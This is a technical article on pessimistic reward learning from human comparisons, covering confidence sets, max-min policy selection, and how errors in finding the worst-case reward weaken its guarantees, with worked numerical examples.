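# Pessimism guarantees in learning from human preferences when the worst-case reward is found only approximately

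## What does pessimism about a learned reward promise, and where does the worst-case step come in?

Pessimistic preference learning trains an AI system from human comparisons when there are too few to settle what people want. People pick the better of two outputs, and a learning algorithm uses many such choices to estimate a reward function, which gives every output a score. The algorithm then trains a policy, the rule by which the system picks its outputs, to score well. A pessimistic method keeps every reward function that explains the choices nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It evaluates each policy with the function that scores it lowest and returns the policy whose lowest score is highest.

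Pessimism was applied to preference data in 2023. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved guarantees for rewards that are linear in known features. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended them to general classes of reward functions, such as neural networks. Both guarantees are proved for an algorithm that finds the least favourable reward exactly. Practical systems search for it by gradient descent, by sampling or with a small ensemble of reward models, and may not find it. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on where the proof uses the exact minimum.

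### From comparisons to a fitted reward

The usual assumption about how people choose is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Given a prompt s and two responses a and b, it sets

P(a preferred to b) = exp r\*(s, a) / (exp r\*(s, a) + exp r\*(s, b)) = σ(r\*(s, a) − r\*(s, b)),

where r\* is the true reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response that is better by 1 unit wins about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 units about 88%. Maximum likelihood then picks, from some class of reward functions, the function r̂ under which the recorded choices were most probable.

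Standard training optimises the policy against r̂ as if it were r\*. But a response can score high under r̂ either because it is good or because r̂ overrates it, and the optimiser uses only the score. Stronger optimisation therefore finds more overrated responses, mostly in regions where the data are thin and r̂ is least reliable.

Zhu and colleagues built an example with four actions, A, B, C and D, in which more data never remove this problem. Two unknown numbers determine the differences in reward between the actions. They are u, the reward of B minus that of C, and w, the reward of A minus that of B. In their linear model, D also exceeds C by w. The true values are u = −1 and w = 0.1, so D is the best action and A and B are bad. Annotators compare A with B many times but B with C only once. B wins that single comparison with a probability of about 27%, and when it does, maximum likelihood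 makes u as large as the reward class allows. A policy that trusts r̂ then picks A or B and loses at least 1 unit of reward relative to D. Further comparisons of A with B give no information about u, so the policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 at every sample size. Zhu and colleagues connect this failure with a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed in trained reward models, where the true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

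### The rewards that stay plausible

Write L(r) for the log-likelihood of the whole data set under a reward r, and G for the class of reward functions under consideration. Zhan and colleagues define the confidence set as

R = { r in G : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }.

The confidence set contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the highest. Zhu and colleagues instead use an ellipsoid around the fitted parameters that is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differ and wide in the others.

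The margin ζ has to be large enough for R to contain r\*. For any fixed preference model other than the true one, the ratio of its likelihood to the true model's has expected value 1, so by Markov's inequality the logarithm of that ratio exceeds log(1/α) with probability at most α. To extend the bound to the whole class, Zhan and colleagues enclose each preference model between one of M pairs of functions and set ζ to a constant times log(M/α). For linear rewards with d features, log M grows roughly in proportion to d. With probability at least 1 − α, no reward in the class then has a log-likelihood more than ζ above that of r\*, so r\* lies in R.

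For every r in R, the reward difference between the two responses in a compared pair is also close to the true difference, with a mean squared error of order κ² log(M/α)/n after n comparisons. The factor κ is large where σ is flat, because when one response almost always wins, the comparisons give little information about how much higher its reward is. For the Bradley-Terry model, κ grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

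All of this concerns differences. Adding 10 to every reward changes no choice probability, so no amount of comparison data can rule the shifted reward out. If a method minimised the plain expected reward over R, the minimum could sink by such a shift until it hit whatever bound the class imposes. Pessimistic methods therefore subtract the value of a fixed reference policy under the same reward:

J(π, r) = (expected reward of π under r) − (expected reward of the reference policy under r).

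The shift now cancels. Zhu and colleagues show why the reference policy is needed using two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second coordinate only, so the uncertainty about either response's reward is unbounded, while the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards is modest. Later work, such as *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps the reference policy for the same reason.

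### The max-min rule and its proof

The exact pessimistic value of a policy π, written J_min(π), is the minimum of J(π, r) over all r in R. The max-min rule returns the policy π̂ with the highest J_min. Its outer step searches over policies, and its inner step finds the worst reward for a given policy. The procedure that carries out the inner step is called the adversary, and the value of π under the reward it returns is called the reported value. If the adversary is exact, the reported value equals J_min(π).

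Now choose any comparator policy π†, for instance the best policy that the data say enough about. Its true advantage over π̂ splits into three parts:

J(π†, r\*) − J(π̂, r\*)
= [ J(π†, r\*) − J_min(π†) ]  (underestimate at the comparator)
+ [ J_min(π†) − J_min(π̂) ]  (outer error)
+ [ J_min(π̂) − J(π̂, r\*) ]  (overestimate at the returned policy).

The identity follows from adding and subtracting J_min at the two policies. The outer error is zero or negative because π̂ maximises J_min. The overestimate is also zero or negative, because r\* is one of the rewards over which J_min takes its minimum. That leaves the underestimate at the comparator, so π̂ loses to π† by no more than the amount by which J_min underestimates the value of π†. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, give this argument for any confidence set that contains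 the truth. Their learner observes rewards directly, but the algebra is the same for preferences.

How large the underestimate can be depends on coverage, which is how well the data pin down the reward differences that matter for π†. Zhan and colleagues measure it with a coefficient C. For each reward r in the class, they take the error that r makes about the comparator's advantage over the reference policy and divide it by the root mean square error that r makes on the compared pairs. C is the largest such ratio, or zero if all are negative. Every reward in R has a small error on the compared pairs, so it follows that

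J(π†, r\*) − J(π̂, r\*) ≤ C · κ · √(c · log(M/α) / n)

for a universal constant c. The bound holds for any comparator with a finite C. If the comparator is the reference policy itself, C is zero, and π̂ is at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend for this reason that the reference be the distribution that produced one side of the compared pairs, since the trained policy then does no worse than its own data.

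For linear rewards, the loss shrinks at the rate √(d/n), and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a bound of the same form for language-model alignment. In each direction of feature space, their coverage measure compares how much the comparator's responses differ from the reference policy's with how much the responses in the data differ from each other.

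When people compare whole episodes, coverage can fail even if the data include every action at every step. Suppose each episode ends with two choices between actions a and b. One reward function gives 1 for each a in these two steps, and another gives 1 for each b. If the data contain only episodes that end in ab or ba, every episode earns 1 under both functions, so the comparisons are coin flips and cannot separate the two. Zhan and colleagues use this construction to show that any learner, pessimistic or not, loses at least half a unit of reward on average under one of the functions, however much data it has.

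To illustrate the rule in the four-action case, suppose A wins 5,250 of 10,000 comparisons with B, and B wins its single comparison with C. Suppose also that u and w lie between −2 and 2, ζ = 3, C is the reference, and a policy is the choice of one action.

| Action | True advantage over C | Under the fitted reward | Worst case in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 2.1 | −1.93 |
| B | −1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
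| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The fitted value u = 2 is based on one comparison. Changing u to −2 lowers the log-likelihood by only 2, which is within the margin, so the worst-case rewards for A and B are very low. The fitted value of w is based on 10,000 comparisons and can hardly change within the margin. The max-min rule therefore picks D, the best action, while maximizing the fitted reward picks A. No annotator compared D with anything, but the data still cover it because its advantage over C depends only on w.

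### Two promises, and the line that needs the exact minimum

The proof gives two separate guarantees. The first, validity, is that the reported value is a lower bound on the true value, J_min(π) ≤ J(π, r\*). In the example, the rule reports 0.05 for D, whose true value is 0.1. Validity holds for every policy at once, including a badly optimised one, and doesn't require coverage. It is also easy to satisfy with a useless bound, since a huge confidence set gives a valid bound far below the true value. The bound is on the policy's advantage over the reference policy, not its absolute score. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves validity separately, for an objective that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

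The other promise, competitiveness, is that the returned policy is nearly as good as any comparator that the data cover. This requires coverage and a successful outer step, as well as a confidence set that contains r\*. Competitiveness matters to a developer who wants a good policy, but one who has to decide whether a trained policy is safe to deploy may care more about validity.

Both promises rest on the same line of the proof:

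J_min(π̂) ≤ J(π̂, r\*).

A minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member of the set, and r\* is a member. This is the only line of the proof that needs the exact minimum. The coverage bound on the underestimate holds for every reward in R, so it still holds if the adversary returns a member that is not the minimiser. The outer step only requires that π̂ maximise the values the adversary returns. Zhan and colleagues use the exact minimiser for the comparison with r\*, but they also call the max-min problem computationally hard in general and suggest alternating gradient steps on a penalised version of it. Their theorem does not cover that procedure. Zhu and colleagues avoid the difficulty for linear rewards, where a formula gives the minimum.

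The line can fail badly in the four-action case. The fitted reward is in R, so an adversary that started its search there and never moved would return 2.1 for action A, whose true advantage is −0.9, and the max-min rule would choose A.

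## For which reward models can the worst reward be found exactly?

A policy's value J(π, r) is linear in the reward function r, so for a fixed policy, the worst-case step minimises a linear function over the confidence set R. How hard this is depends on the shape of R. The inner gap δ(π) is the reported value minus the exact pessimistic value J_min(π). For a few kinds of set, a formula gives the exact minimum, so the gap is zero. For convex sets in general, a standard solver can make the gap arbitrarily small.

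### Linear rewards and an ellipsoid

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r_θ(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), with unknown weights θ. Let x be the mean feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference policy's responses. Then J(π, r_θ) = θᵀx, and the worst-case step needs only these d numbers from the policy. The usual confidence set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂:

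R = { θ : (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ ρ² }.

The matrix Σ is the data covariance, up to scale. It is the sum of zzᵀ over the compared pairs, where z is the difference between the features of the two responses. A small multiple of the identity makes it invertible if the pairs leave some direction out. Now write Δ = θ − θ̂. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

Δᵀx = (Σ^(1/2)Δ)ᵀ(Σ^(−1/2)x) ≥ −ρ √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

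with equality at Δ = −ρ Σ⁻¹x / √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x). Hence

J_min(π) = θ̂ᵀx − ρ √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

Zhu and colleagues use this formula in their algorithm. The first term is the fitted value, and the second is a penalty that is large if the policy's responses differ from the reference policy's in a direction in which the compared responses seldom differed from each other. In the four-action example the weights are u and w, and Σ is diagonal with entries 1 and 10,000, the numbers of comparisons that bear on each weight. With C as the reference, x is (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for D, and the penalties are about ρ, ρ and ρ/100. At ρ = 4 the worst values are −1.9, −2.0 and 0.06, close to those of the likelihood set, and D again has the highest.

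Zhu and colleagues also cap the length of θ, but their formula leaves out the cap. Its value can therefore be lower than the minimum over the capped set but never higher, so it is still a valid lower bound.

Finding the worst reward exactly also makes the outer step easier. J_min is concave in the policy's response probabilities because it is a minimum of linear functions, and the gradient of J with the worst reward held fixed is a supergradient of J_min.

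Language-model researchers apply the formula to the last layer of a reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) called the minimisation over all of a reward model's weights intractable. They froze everything below the last layer, put an ellipsoid around the last layer's weights and obtained a closed form, which turns the max-min problem into ordinary gradient ascent on a corrected reward. Once the inverse matrix is stored, computing a response's uncertainty takes about d² operations. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalised responses that lie far from the starting model's responses in the reward model's latent space, and proved that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that space. Fixed features or a last-layer approximation make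 the minimisation exact, but over a simpler set than the one a neural reward model implies, and that simpler set may not contain r\*.

### One interval per response

A simpler set gives each response its own interval, from r̂(s, a) − h(s, a) to r̂(s, a) + h(s, a). Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, minimised the policy's expected reward over such a set. The worst reward is then the lower end of every interval, whatever the policy. Their objective also charges the policy β times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. With that term the outer step has a closed form as well:

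π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp( (r̂(s, a) − h(s, a)) / β ).

A developer who already has a policy trained on the fitted reward can multiply its response probabilities by exp(−h/β) and renormalise, with no retraining.

Ahmed and colleagues derive h from a graph whose nodes are responses and whose edges are weighted by how many times the two responses were compared. The graph yields an ellipsoid that contains the true rewards with high probability, and the intervals form the smallest box around that ellipsoid. In a gridworld test, their method earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for the standard method, and had 73% fewer constraint violations. Their language-model test reweights responses by a separate ambiguity score instead of using the intervals, so it provides no evidence about this worst-case step.

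If the method subtracts the reference policy's value, as J does, the lower ends are no longer always the worst. J multiplies the reward of response a by π(a|s) − π_ref(a|s). The minimum takes the lower end where this weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative, which gives

J_min(π) = J(π, r̂) − E_s Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_ref(a|s)| · h(s, a).

The step is still exact and takes little compute when the responses are few enough to list. But the box drops the link between one response's reward and another's, which is all that comparisons measure. In the four-action example, suppose B is the reference and we evaluate A. The 10,000 comparisons between the two put A's advantage at 0.05 or more. But relative to C, A's reward could be as low as −1.93 and B's as high as 2, and a box built from those intervals allows both at once. Its worst value for A is therefore −3.93, which is a valid lower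 bound but too loose to be useful.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for ellipsoids. Penalising each response for its own uncertainty is more conservative than using a single worst reward for the whole policy, because the length of an average vector is at most the average of the vectors' lengths. Errors that point in different directions therefore partly cancel in the policy's mean, but they don't cancel when each response is penalised separately.

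### Finite lists of rewards

If R is a list of K reward functions, the worst-case step computes J(π, r) for each and takes the lowest. Adding every weighted average of the list's members changes nothing, because the value under an average cannot be lower than the lowest value among the members. The step is therefore exact for the list's whole convex hull, and r\* needs only to be in the hull. (A list that stands in for a larger set is another matter, since its minimum can miss the larger set's.)

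The order of the operations matters here. Taking the lowest expected reward over the list selects one member for the whole policy. Many ensemble methods instead take the lowest member separately for each response and average afterwards, which lets the worst member change from response to response. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that this amounts to replacing the list by the box around it. They study Q-values, which estimate the long-run return of each action, but the algebra is the same. They trained agents with a box, a convex hull and an ellipsoid built from the same kind of ensemble. On their smallest data sets the scores, on a scale where 100 is the return of a reference optimal policy, were:

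| Task | Box | Convex hull | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| RiverSwim | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 |

The ellipsoid here covers 90% of the ensemble, so it leaves out some outlying members. All three worst-case steps are exact, and the differences come from the sets. With a hundred times as much data, these differences nearly vanish on the first three tasks.

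### Convex likelihood sets

Minimising the reward over the likelihood set with margin ζ generally has no closed-form solution, but for linear rewards it is a convex problem. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison adds a term log σ(θᵀz) to the log-likelihood, where z is the winner's features minus the loser's. This term is concave in θ, so the likelihood set is convex. The objective θᵀx is linear, so every local minimum is global, and a solver can bring the inner gap below any tolerance ε and certify that it has done so.

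The likelihood set can also be much tighter than an ellipsoid. For linear rewards, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) uses a known margin that grows in proportion to d, logarithmically with the number of comparisons and about linearly with the assumed bound on θ. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a Taylor expansion to relax a likelihood set of this kind to an ellipsoid, which multiplies the squared radius by κ, a factor that can be very large. The closed form therefore comes with a looser set, and a solver avoids this but must run an optimisation for every policy. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause, 2023) shows that such sets take the shape of the likelihood, which need not be an ellipsoid, and extends the construction to kernel models, whose rewards are linear in a possibly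 infinite list of features.

Finding the worst reward can be a non-convex problem even when rewards are linear. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) starts with a set of parameters θ whose distance measure changes with θ. Searching this set is a non-convex problem, even though the model is linear inside the logistic function. The paper replaces the set with a convex relaxation, which weakens the guarantee only slightly. Its algorithm searches for the best parameter, but a search for the worst faces the same obstacle.

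Richer models of the annotators can make the negative log-likelihood nonconvex too. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let an annotator's reliability depend on their background and learned it together with the reward. The likelihood then depends on the product of reliability and reward difference. The negative log-likelihood is convex in either set of parameters when the other is fixed, but not necessarily in both together. They fit the model by alternating gradient steps, and their convergence proof requires a starting point close enough to the true parameters.

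### A Gaussian posterior

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, drop the hard set. They describe the reward of each response by a probability distribution p, which might come from an ensemble or from a Bayesian last layer. The adversary may replace p by any distribution Q but pays β times the KL divergence from p. The minimum has a closed form:

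min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the expectation on the right is exp(−μ/β + v/(2β²)), and the whole expression is exactly μ − v/(2β). The minimising Q is the same Gaussian shifted down by v/β, and the penalty adds back half of that shift. Developers had already used the mean minus a hand-tuned multiple of the variance as a heuristic, and the derivation sets that multiple to 1/(2β). For an ensemble, the general formula approaches the average of the members' rewards as β grows and the lowest member's reward as β shrinks. Hahami and colleagues also use β to keep the policy near the reference policy, and say they use the same value for both only for simplicity.

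This formula gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Even if the posterior is correct, the true reward of a given response has about a 31% chance of falling below μ − v/(2β) when the standard deviation equals β, and about a 2% chance when the standard deviation is four times β. The formula also treats each response separately, as intervals do.

The result is exact only when the reward distribution p is known. With five ensemble members, the relative error of the estimated variance is about 71%. Averaging exp(−r/β) over a few sampled rewards, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β, gives an estimate of the worst reward that is too optimistic on average.

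### Why neural rewards break exactness

Zhu and colleagues warn that their algorithm may not be possible to implement when the reward is a neural network. J is still linear in the reward function, but the adversary can change that function only through the network's weights, and the reward is not linear in the weights.

A single unit is enough to show the effect. Let z be some feature of a response, let θ lie between 0 and 3, and let the reward be −max(0, θz − 1). If z is at most 0.3 for every response in the data and every response of the reference policy, all of these responses get a reward of 0 for every θ, so every θ fits the data equally well. Suppose the trained policy's responses have z = 1 and the fitted value is θ = 0.5. J and its slope are both 0 there, so gradient descent stays at θ = 0.5 and returns 0. But J is −2 at θ = 3, so the inner gap is 2, and it can't be detected from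 the gradient.

The likelihood set is also no longer convex. For example, suppose the reward is p·q·z with weights p and q, as in a network with one linear hidden unit, and the data restrict the product pq to between 1 and 2. The set then contains the weights (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5) but not their midpoint (0, 0), which gives every response a reward of zero. The log-likelihood is still concave in the rewards, but this doesn't help the solver, because a network of the same size generally can't produce the average of two networks' rewards. Without convexity, a point that no small step improves may be far from the minimum.

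Sampling introduces a further error, even for linear rewards. J is an expectation over prompts and responses, and a language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so the adversary works with a sample. If reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, a batch of 1,000 independent responses estimates J for a fixed reward with a standard error of about 0.03, which is more than half of D's worst-case value in the example. Minimising over R on the same batch adds a bias, because the search also fits the batch's noise. On average, the exact minimum over the batch is at or below J_min(π), while the reward that attains it has a value at or above J_min(π) on fresh responses. The batch minimum can therefore seem pessimistic enough even when the adversary has found the wrong reward.

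A closed-form worst reward can also become approximate when part of the formula has to be estimated. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst reward among those with a given correlation to a proxy reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Their formula depends on the ratio between how often the trained policy and the reference policy visit each situation and action, which a classifier network has to estimate. In an earlier method with a similar penalty, the classifier received only a few gradient updates per round, and the resulting policies still visited places that the reference policy never does, where the penalty should have grown without limit. Training the classifier for longer sharply reduced those visits. The error bound that Liu, Sun and Zheng prove for the ratio shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4) in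 the number of samples n, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many samples.

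## How does an error in the worst-case step change the final guarantee?

Suppose that for each policy π the adversary returns a reward r_π in R that may not be the worst one. The reported value is then V(π) = J(π, r_π). The inner gap δ(π) = V(π) − J_min(π) is nonnegative because r_π belongs to R. The outer step can compare policies only by their reported values, so it searches for the highest V instead of the highest J_min. The outer error η is the amount by which V(π̂), the reported value of the returned policy π̂, falls short of the highest V.

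### The three-term proof with a gap

The proof for the exact method splits the loss against a comparator π† into three parts. The same split works with V in place of J_min:

J(π†, r\*) − J(π̂, r\*)
= [ J(π†, r\*) − V(π†) ]
+ [ V(π†) − V(π̂) ]
+ [ V(π̂) − J(π̂, r\*) ].

Since V(π†) = J_min(π†) + δ(π†), the first bracket is the old underestimate at the comparator minus δ(π†). Coverage bounds the old underestimate by some number U(π†). The second bracket is at most η. The third equals δ(π̂) plus J_min(π̂) − J(π̂, r\*), and that difference is zero or negative because r\* is in R. Adding up,

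J(π†, r\*) − J(π̂, r\*) ≤ U(π†) + η + δ(π̂) − δ(π†).

If the error in the worst-case step is at most ε at every policy, π̂ loses at most U(π†) + η + ε to the comparator π†, where U(π†) is the coverage term and η is the outer error. For example, with U(π†) = 0.10, η = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.17, compared with 0.12 if the worst-case step were exact.

A two-response example shows that the bound can't be improved in general. Suppose R contains only the true reward r\* and one other reward r′, the reference policy has value zero under both, and the adversary returns r′ for every policy.

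| Response | Value under r\* | Value under r′ | J_min | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The adversary is exact for Q and has a gap of 0.05 for P. An outer step with an error of 0.02 may then return P, which is worse than Q by the full 0.17. With an exact adversary, the reported values would be 0 and 0.07, and the same outer step would have to return Q.

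### Only the gap at the returned policy hurts

The two gaps enter the bound with opposite signs. A gap at π̂ makes a poor policy look better than it is, while a gap at π† makes a good policy look better than its worst case and so more likely to be selected. If the gap were the same at every policy, the two would cancel, because adding a constant to every reported value doesn't change the ranking. Differences in the gap between policies therefore weaken the competitiveness guarantee, and an adversary that is uniformly poor can weaken it less than one that is accurate for most policies and fails on a few.

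*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a general form of this asymmetry for any decision-maker who maximises a proxy f̂ in place of a true objective f. The loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if there is at least one near-optimal choice that the proxy doesn't underrate by much. The second is the largest overestimate over all choices, so a single badly overrated choice can make the loss large. In the bound above, only the overestimate at π̂ counts, but π̂ isn't known before training, so a guarantee given in advance has to limit the gap at every policy that the outer step might return.

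The lower bound thus has to be tight at the comparator, but at every other policy it only has to be a valid lower bound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) draws this distinction for reinforcement learning from a fixed data set. Coverage makes the bound tight at the comparator for every member of R, so the adversary only has to minimize well at the policies that might wrongly be chosen.

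The policies that a failed search can overrate by a large amount are mostly those that the data cover badly. In the four-action example from the first section, D's value ranges only from about 0.05 to 0.15 over the confidence set R. Its true value is 0.10, so an adversary that stays in R can overrate D by no more than about 0.05, however badly it searches. A's value ranges from −1.93 to more than 2, and its true value is −0.9, so a failed search can overrate A by about 3 units.

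*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) splits the loss of a learned policy into spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error. The term "optimisation error" can mislead here because it covers only the policy step, so it corresponds to η. Spurious correlation is the paper's name for the tendency, described in the first section, to choose options that look better in the data than they are. A large enough uncertainty penalty makes this term zero or negative. If the adversary stops too early, the penalty is too small and the inner gap appears as spurious correlation.

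The reference policy, which collected the data, has J = 0 under every reward, so its coverage term is zero, and so is its gap, which could otherwise improve the guarantee. An exact method returns a policy at least as good as the reference. With an inexact adversary, π̂ is only guaranteed to be worse than the reference by at most η + δ(π̂). A developer who adopted pessimism to avoid doing worse than the reference loses that assurance first, and more comparisons restore it only if they also shrink δ(π̂).

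### What happens to validity and competitiveness

Validity meant that the reported value is a lower bound on the true one. With an inexact adversary, the statement becomes

V(π̂) − δ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂, r\*),

so V(π̂) alone may be too high. If the developer knows that the gap is at most ε, subtracting ε restores the lower bound. The price can matter when the advantage is small. Action D has an exact pessimistic value of 0.05, and with ε = 0.05 its corrected value lies somewhere between 0 and 0.05. At the low end, the bound no longer shows that D is better than the reference.

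Subtracting ε from every reported value corrects those values but doesn't change which policy has the highest one, so the extra ε in the loss bound remains.

Robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under the worst value of uncertain parameters, has long accounted for error in the worst-case step in this way. In *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016), a solution may violate its constraints by at most ε, and the worst-case search is accurate to within τε, for some τ between 0 and 1. The algorithm accepts a solution only if the violation it finds is at most (1 − τ)ε, so the true violation is at most ε even if the search underestimates it by τε.

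The competitiveness guarantee keeps its form, but with fixed errors, more data alone cannot bring the bound to zero. The coverage term shrinks at the rate 1/√n in the number of comparisons n, while a fixed ε does not shrink. In the example above, a hundred times as much data would reduce the coverage term from 0.10 to 0.01 and the bound from 0.17 to 0.08. No amount of data would bring the bound below 0.07, the sum of the outer error and ε. To keep the usual rate, both errors have to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, so a larger data set also requires a more accurate search.

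The factor in front of ε is 1 because the adversary responds directly to the returned policy, but other algorithms can have a larger factor. In *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) alternated between an approximate worst-case search and an approximate solver for the original problem, each with an additive error of ε. Their search may cover a non-convex set as long as the objective is linear in the uncertain parameters, which is also the case for J and R. Each search is run against the sum of all past solutions plus random noise, rather than against the latest solution. The final solution violates each constraint by at most 4ε with high probability. Of this, 2ε comes from errors in the worst-case search, ε from the solver, and the rest from the finite number of rounds.

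### The proof needs less than a near-minimum

The third bracket compares V(π̂) with the value under r\*, and the minimum over R enters only as a means of bounding it. The proof therefore goes through whenever

J(π̂, r_π̂) ≤ J(π̂, r\*) + ε.

The returned policy's value under the returned reward may exceed its value under the true reward by at most ε, but the returned reward may be far from the worst member of R. In the four-action example, action A has a worst value of −1.93 and a true value of −0.9. An adversary that reported −0.9 would have a gap of 1.03, and the lower bound would still be valid. To report that value, it would only have to lower the unknown u from its fitted value of 2 to −1, about three quarters of the way to the limit of −2.

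The bound with δ(π̂) is pessimistic about this. The actual overestimate is

V(π̂) − J(π̂, r\*) = δ(π̂) − [ J(π̂, r\*) − J_min(π̂) ],

and the term in brackets is slack that an exact adversary leaves unused. A large inner gap is therefore compatible with a perfectly sound lower bound, which may be one reason why crude adversaries sometimes do well in experiments.

But a developer cannot rely on this slack, because the weaker condition depends on r\*, and the developer knows from the data only that r\* lies in R. To guarantee the condition, the developer would have to show that V(π̂) ≤ J(π̂, r) + ε for every r in R. The smallest value of the right-hand side is J_min(π̂) + ε, so this is equivalent to near-minimality, δ(π̂) ≤ ε. Checking the weaker condition directly would require knowing the true value of π̂, which would make a lower bound on it unnecessary.

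### Errors proportional to the reduction

An additive error ε is natural for a solver that stops at a set tolerance, but approximation algorithms for hard problems usually guarantee a fraction of the optimum instead. Garber (2017), in *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms*, studies learning with such algorithms because many NP-hard problems have efficient ones. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) proves its results for a multiplicative error in the solver that picks the decision, and notes that they extend easily to an additive one. The choice between additive and multiplicative error has larger consequences in the worst-case step of a pessimistic method, where it also matters which quantity the fraction refers to.

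Let the adversary start from the fitted reward r̂ and always achieve at least a fraction α of the possible reduction. (In the first section, α was the failure probability of the confidence set. From here to the end of this section it is this fraction.) Formally,

J(π, r̂) − V(π) ≥ α · [ J(π, r̂) − J_min(π) ].

For linear rewards and an ellipsoid of radius ρ, the full reduction is ρ·s(π), where s(π) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) and x is the difference in mean features between the policy and the reference. The gap is then at most (1 − α)·ρ·s(π). This bound is small for well-covered policies, but it can be very large when x points in a direction that the comparisons barely cover, so no single modest ε works for all policies.

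The remedy is to give the adversary a larger ellipsoid, with radius ρ/α. The largest possible reduction is then (ρ/α)·s(π), and the adversary finds at least a fraction α of it. That is at least α·(ρ/α)·s(π) = ρ·s(π), the full reduction for the original ellipsoid. The reported value is therefore at most J_min(π) computed with the original radius, so validity holds without subtracting an error term.

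The four-action example had ρ = 4. The last two columns below show an adversary that achieves exactly half the reduction, first with the original radius and then with twice that radius.

| Action | True value | Exact, radius 4 | Half, radius 4 | Half, radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | −1.9 | 0.10 | −1.9 |
| B | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.00 | −2.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

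With the original radius and only half the reduction, A scores higher than D, so the max-min rule returns an action that is 0.9 worse than the reference. Doubling the radius restores the exact values and the right choice.

The cost falls on coverage. Li and colleagues bound the loss by the greatest distance between the true weights and any member of the set. The true weights lie within ρ of the fitted ones, and the returned weights within ρ/α, so the underestimate at the comparator is at most

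(1 + 1/α) · ρ · s(π†),

compared with 2·ρ·s(π†) for an exact adversary and the original radius. At α = 0.5 the coverage term grows by half. If it was 0.10 before, it is now 0.15, and with an outer error of 0.02 the loss is at most 0.17. The earlier example with ε = 0.05 gave the same figure, but here the reported value is already a lower bound.

This term is larger because α is only a minimum. An adversary guaranteed to find half the reduction may find all of it for some policies, and on the enlarged ellipsoid it then lowers their values too much. D's reported value could be as low as 0.02. With α = 0.25 and a radius of 16, it could drop to −0.06, and the rule might choose the reference even though D is better.

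Enlarging the radius is still usually worthwhile, because it makes the loss in the guarantee depend on the comparator rather than the returned policy. Buckman and colleagues show what happens without it in their analysis of partial pessimism, which subtracts only a fraction α of each policy's uncertainty. Their bound contains 1 + α times the uncertainty of one good policy, plus 1 − α times the largest uncertainty of any policy. The second term disappears only at α = 1. They argue that this term will usually be large in realistic tasks, where there are far more policies than data, but add that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1.

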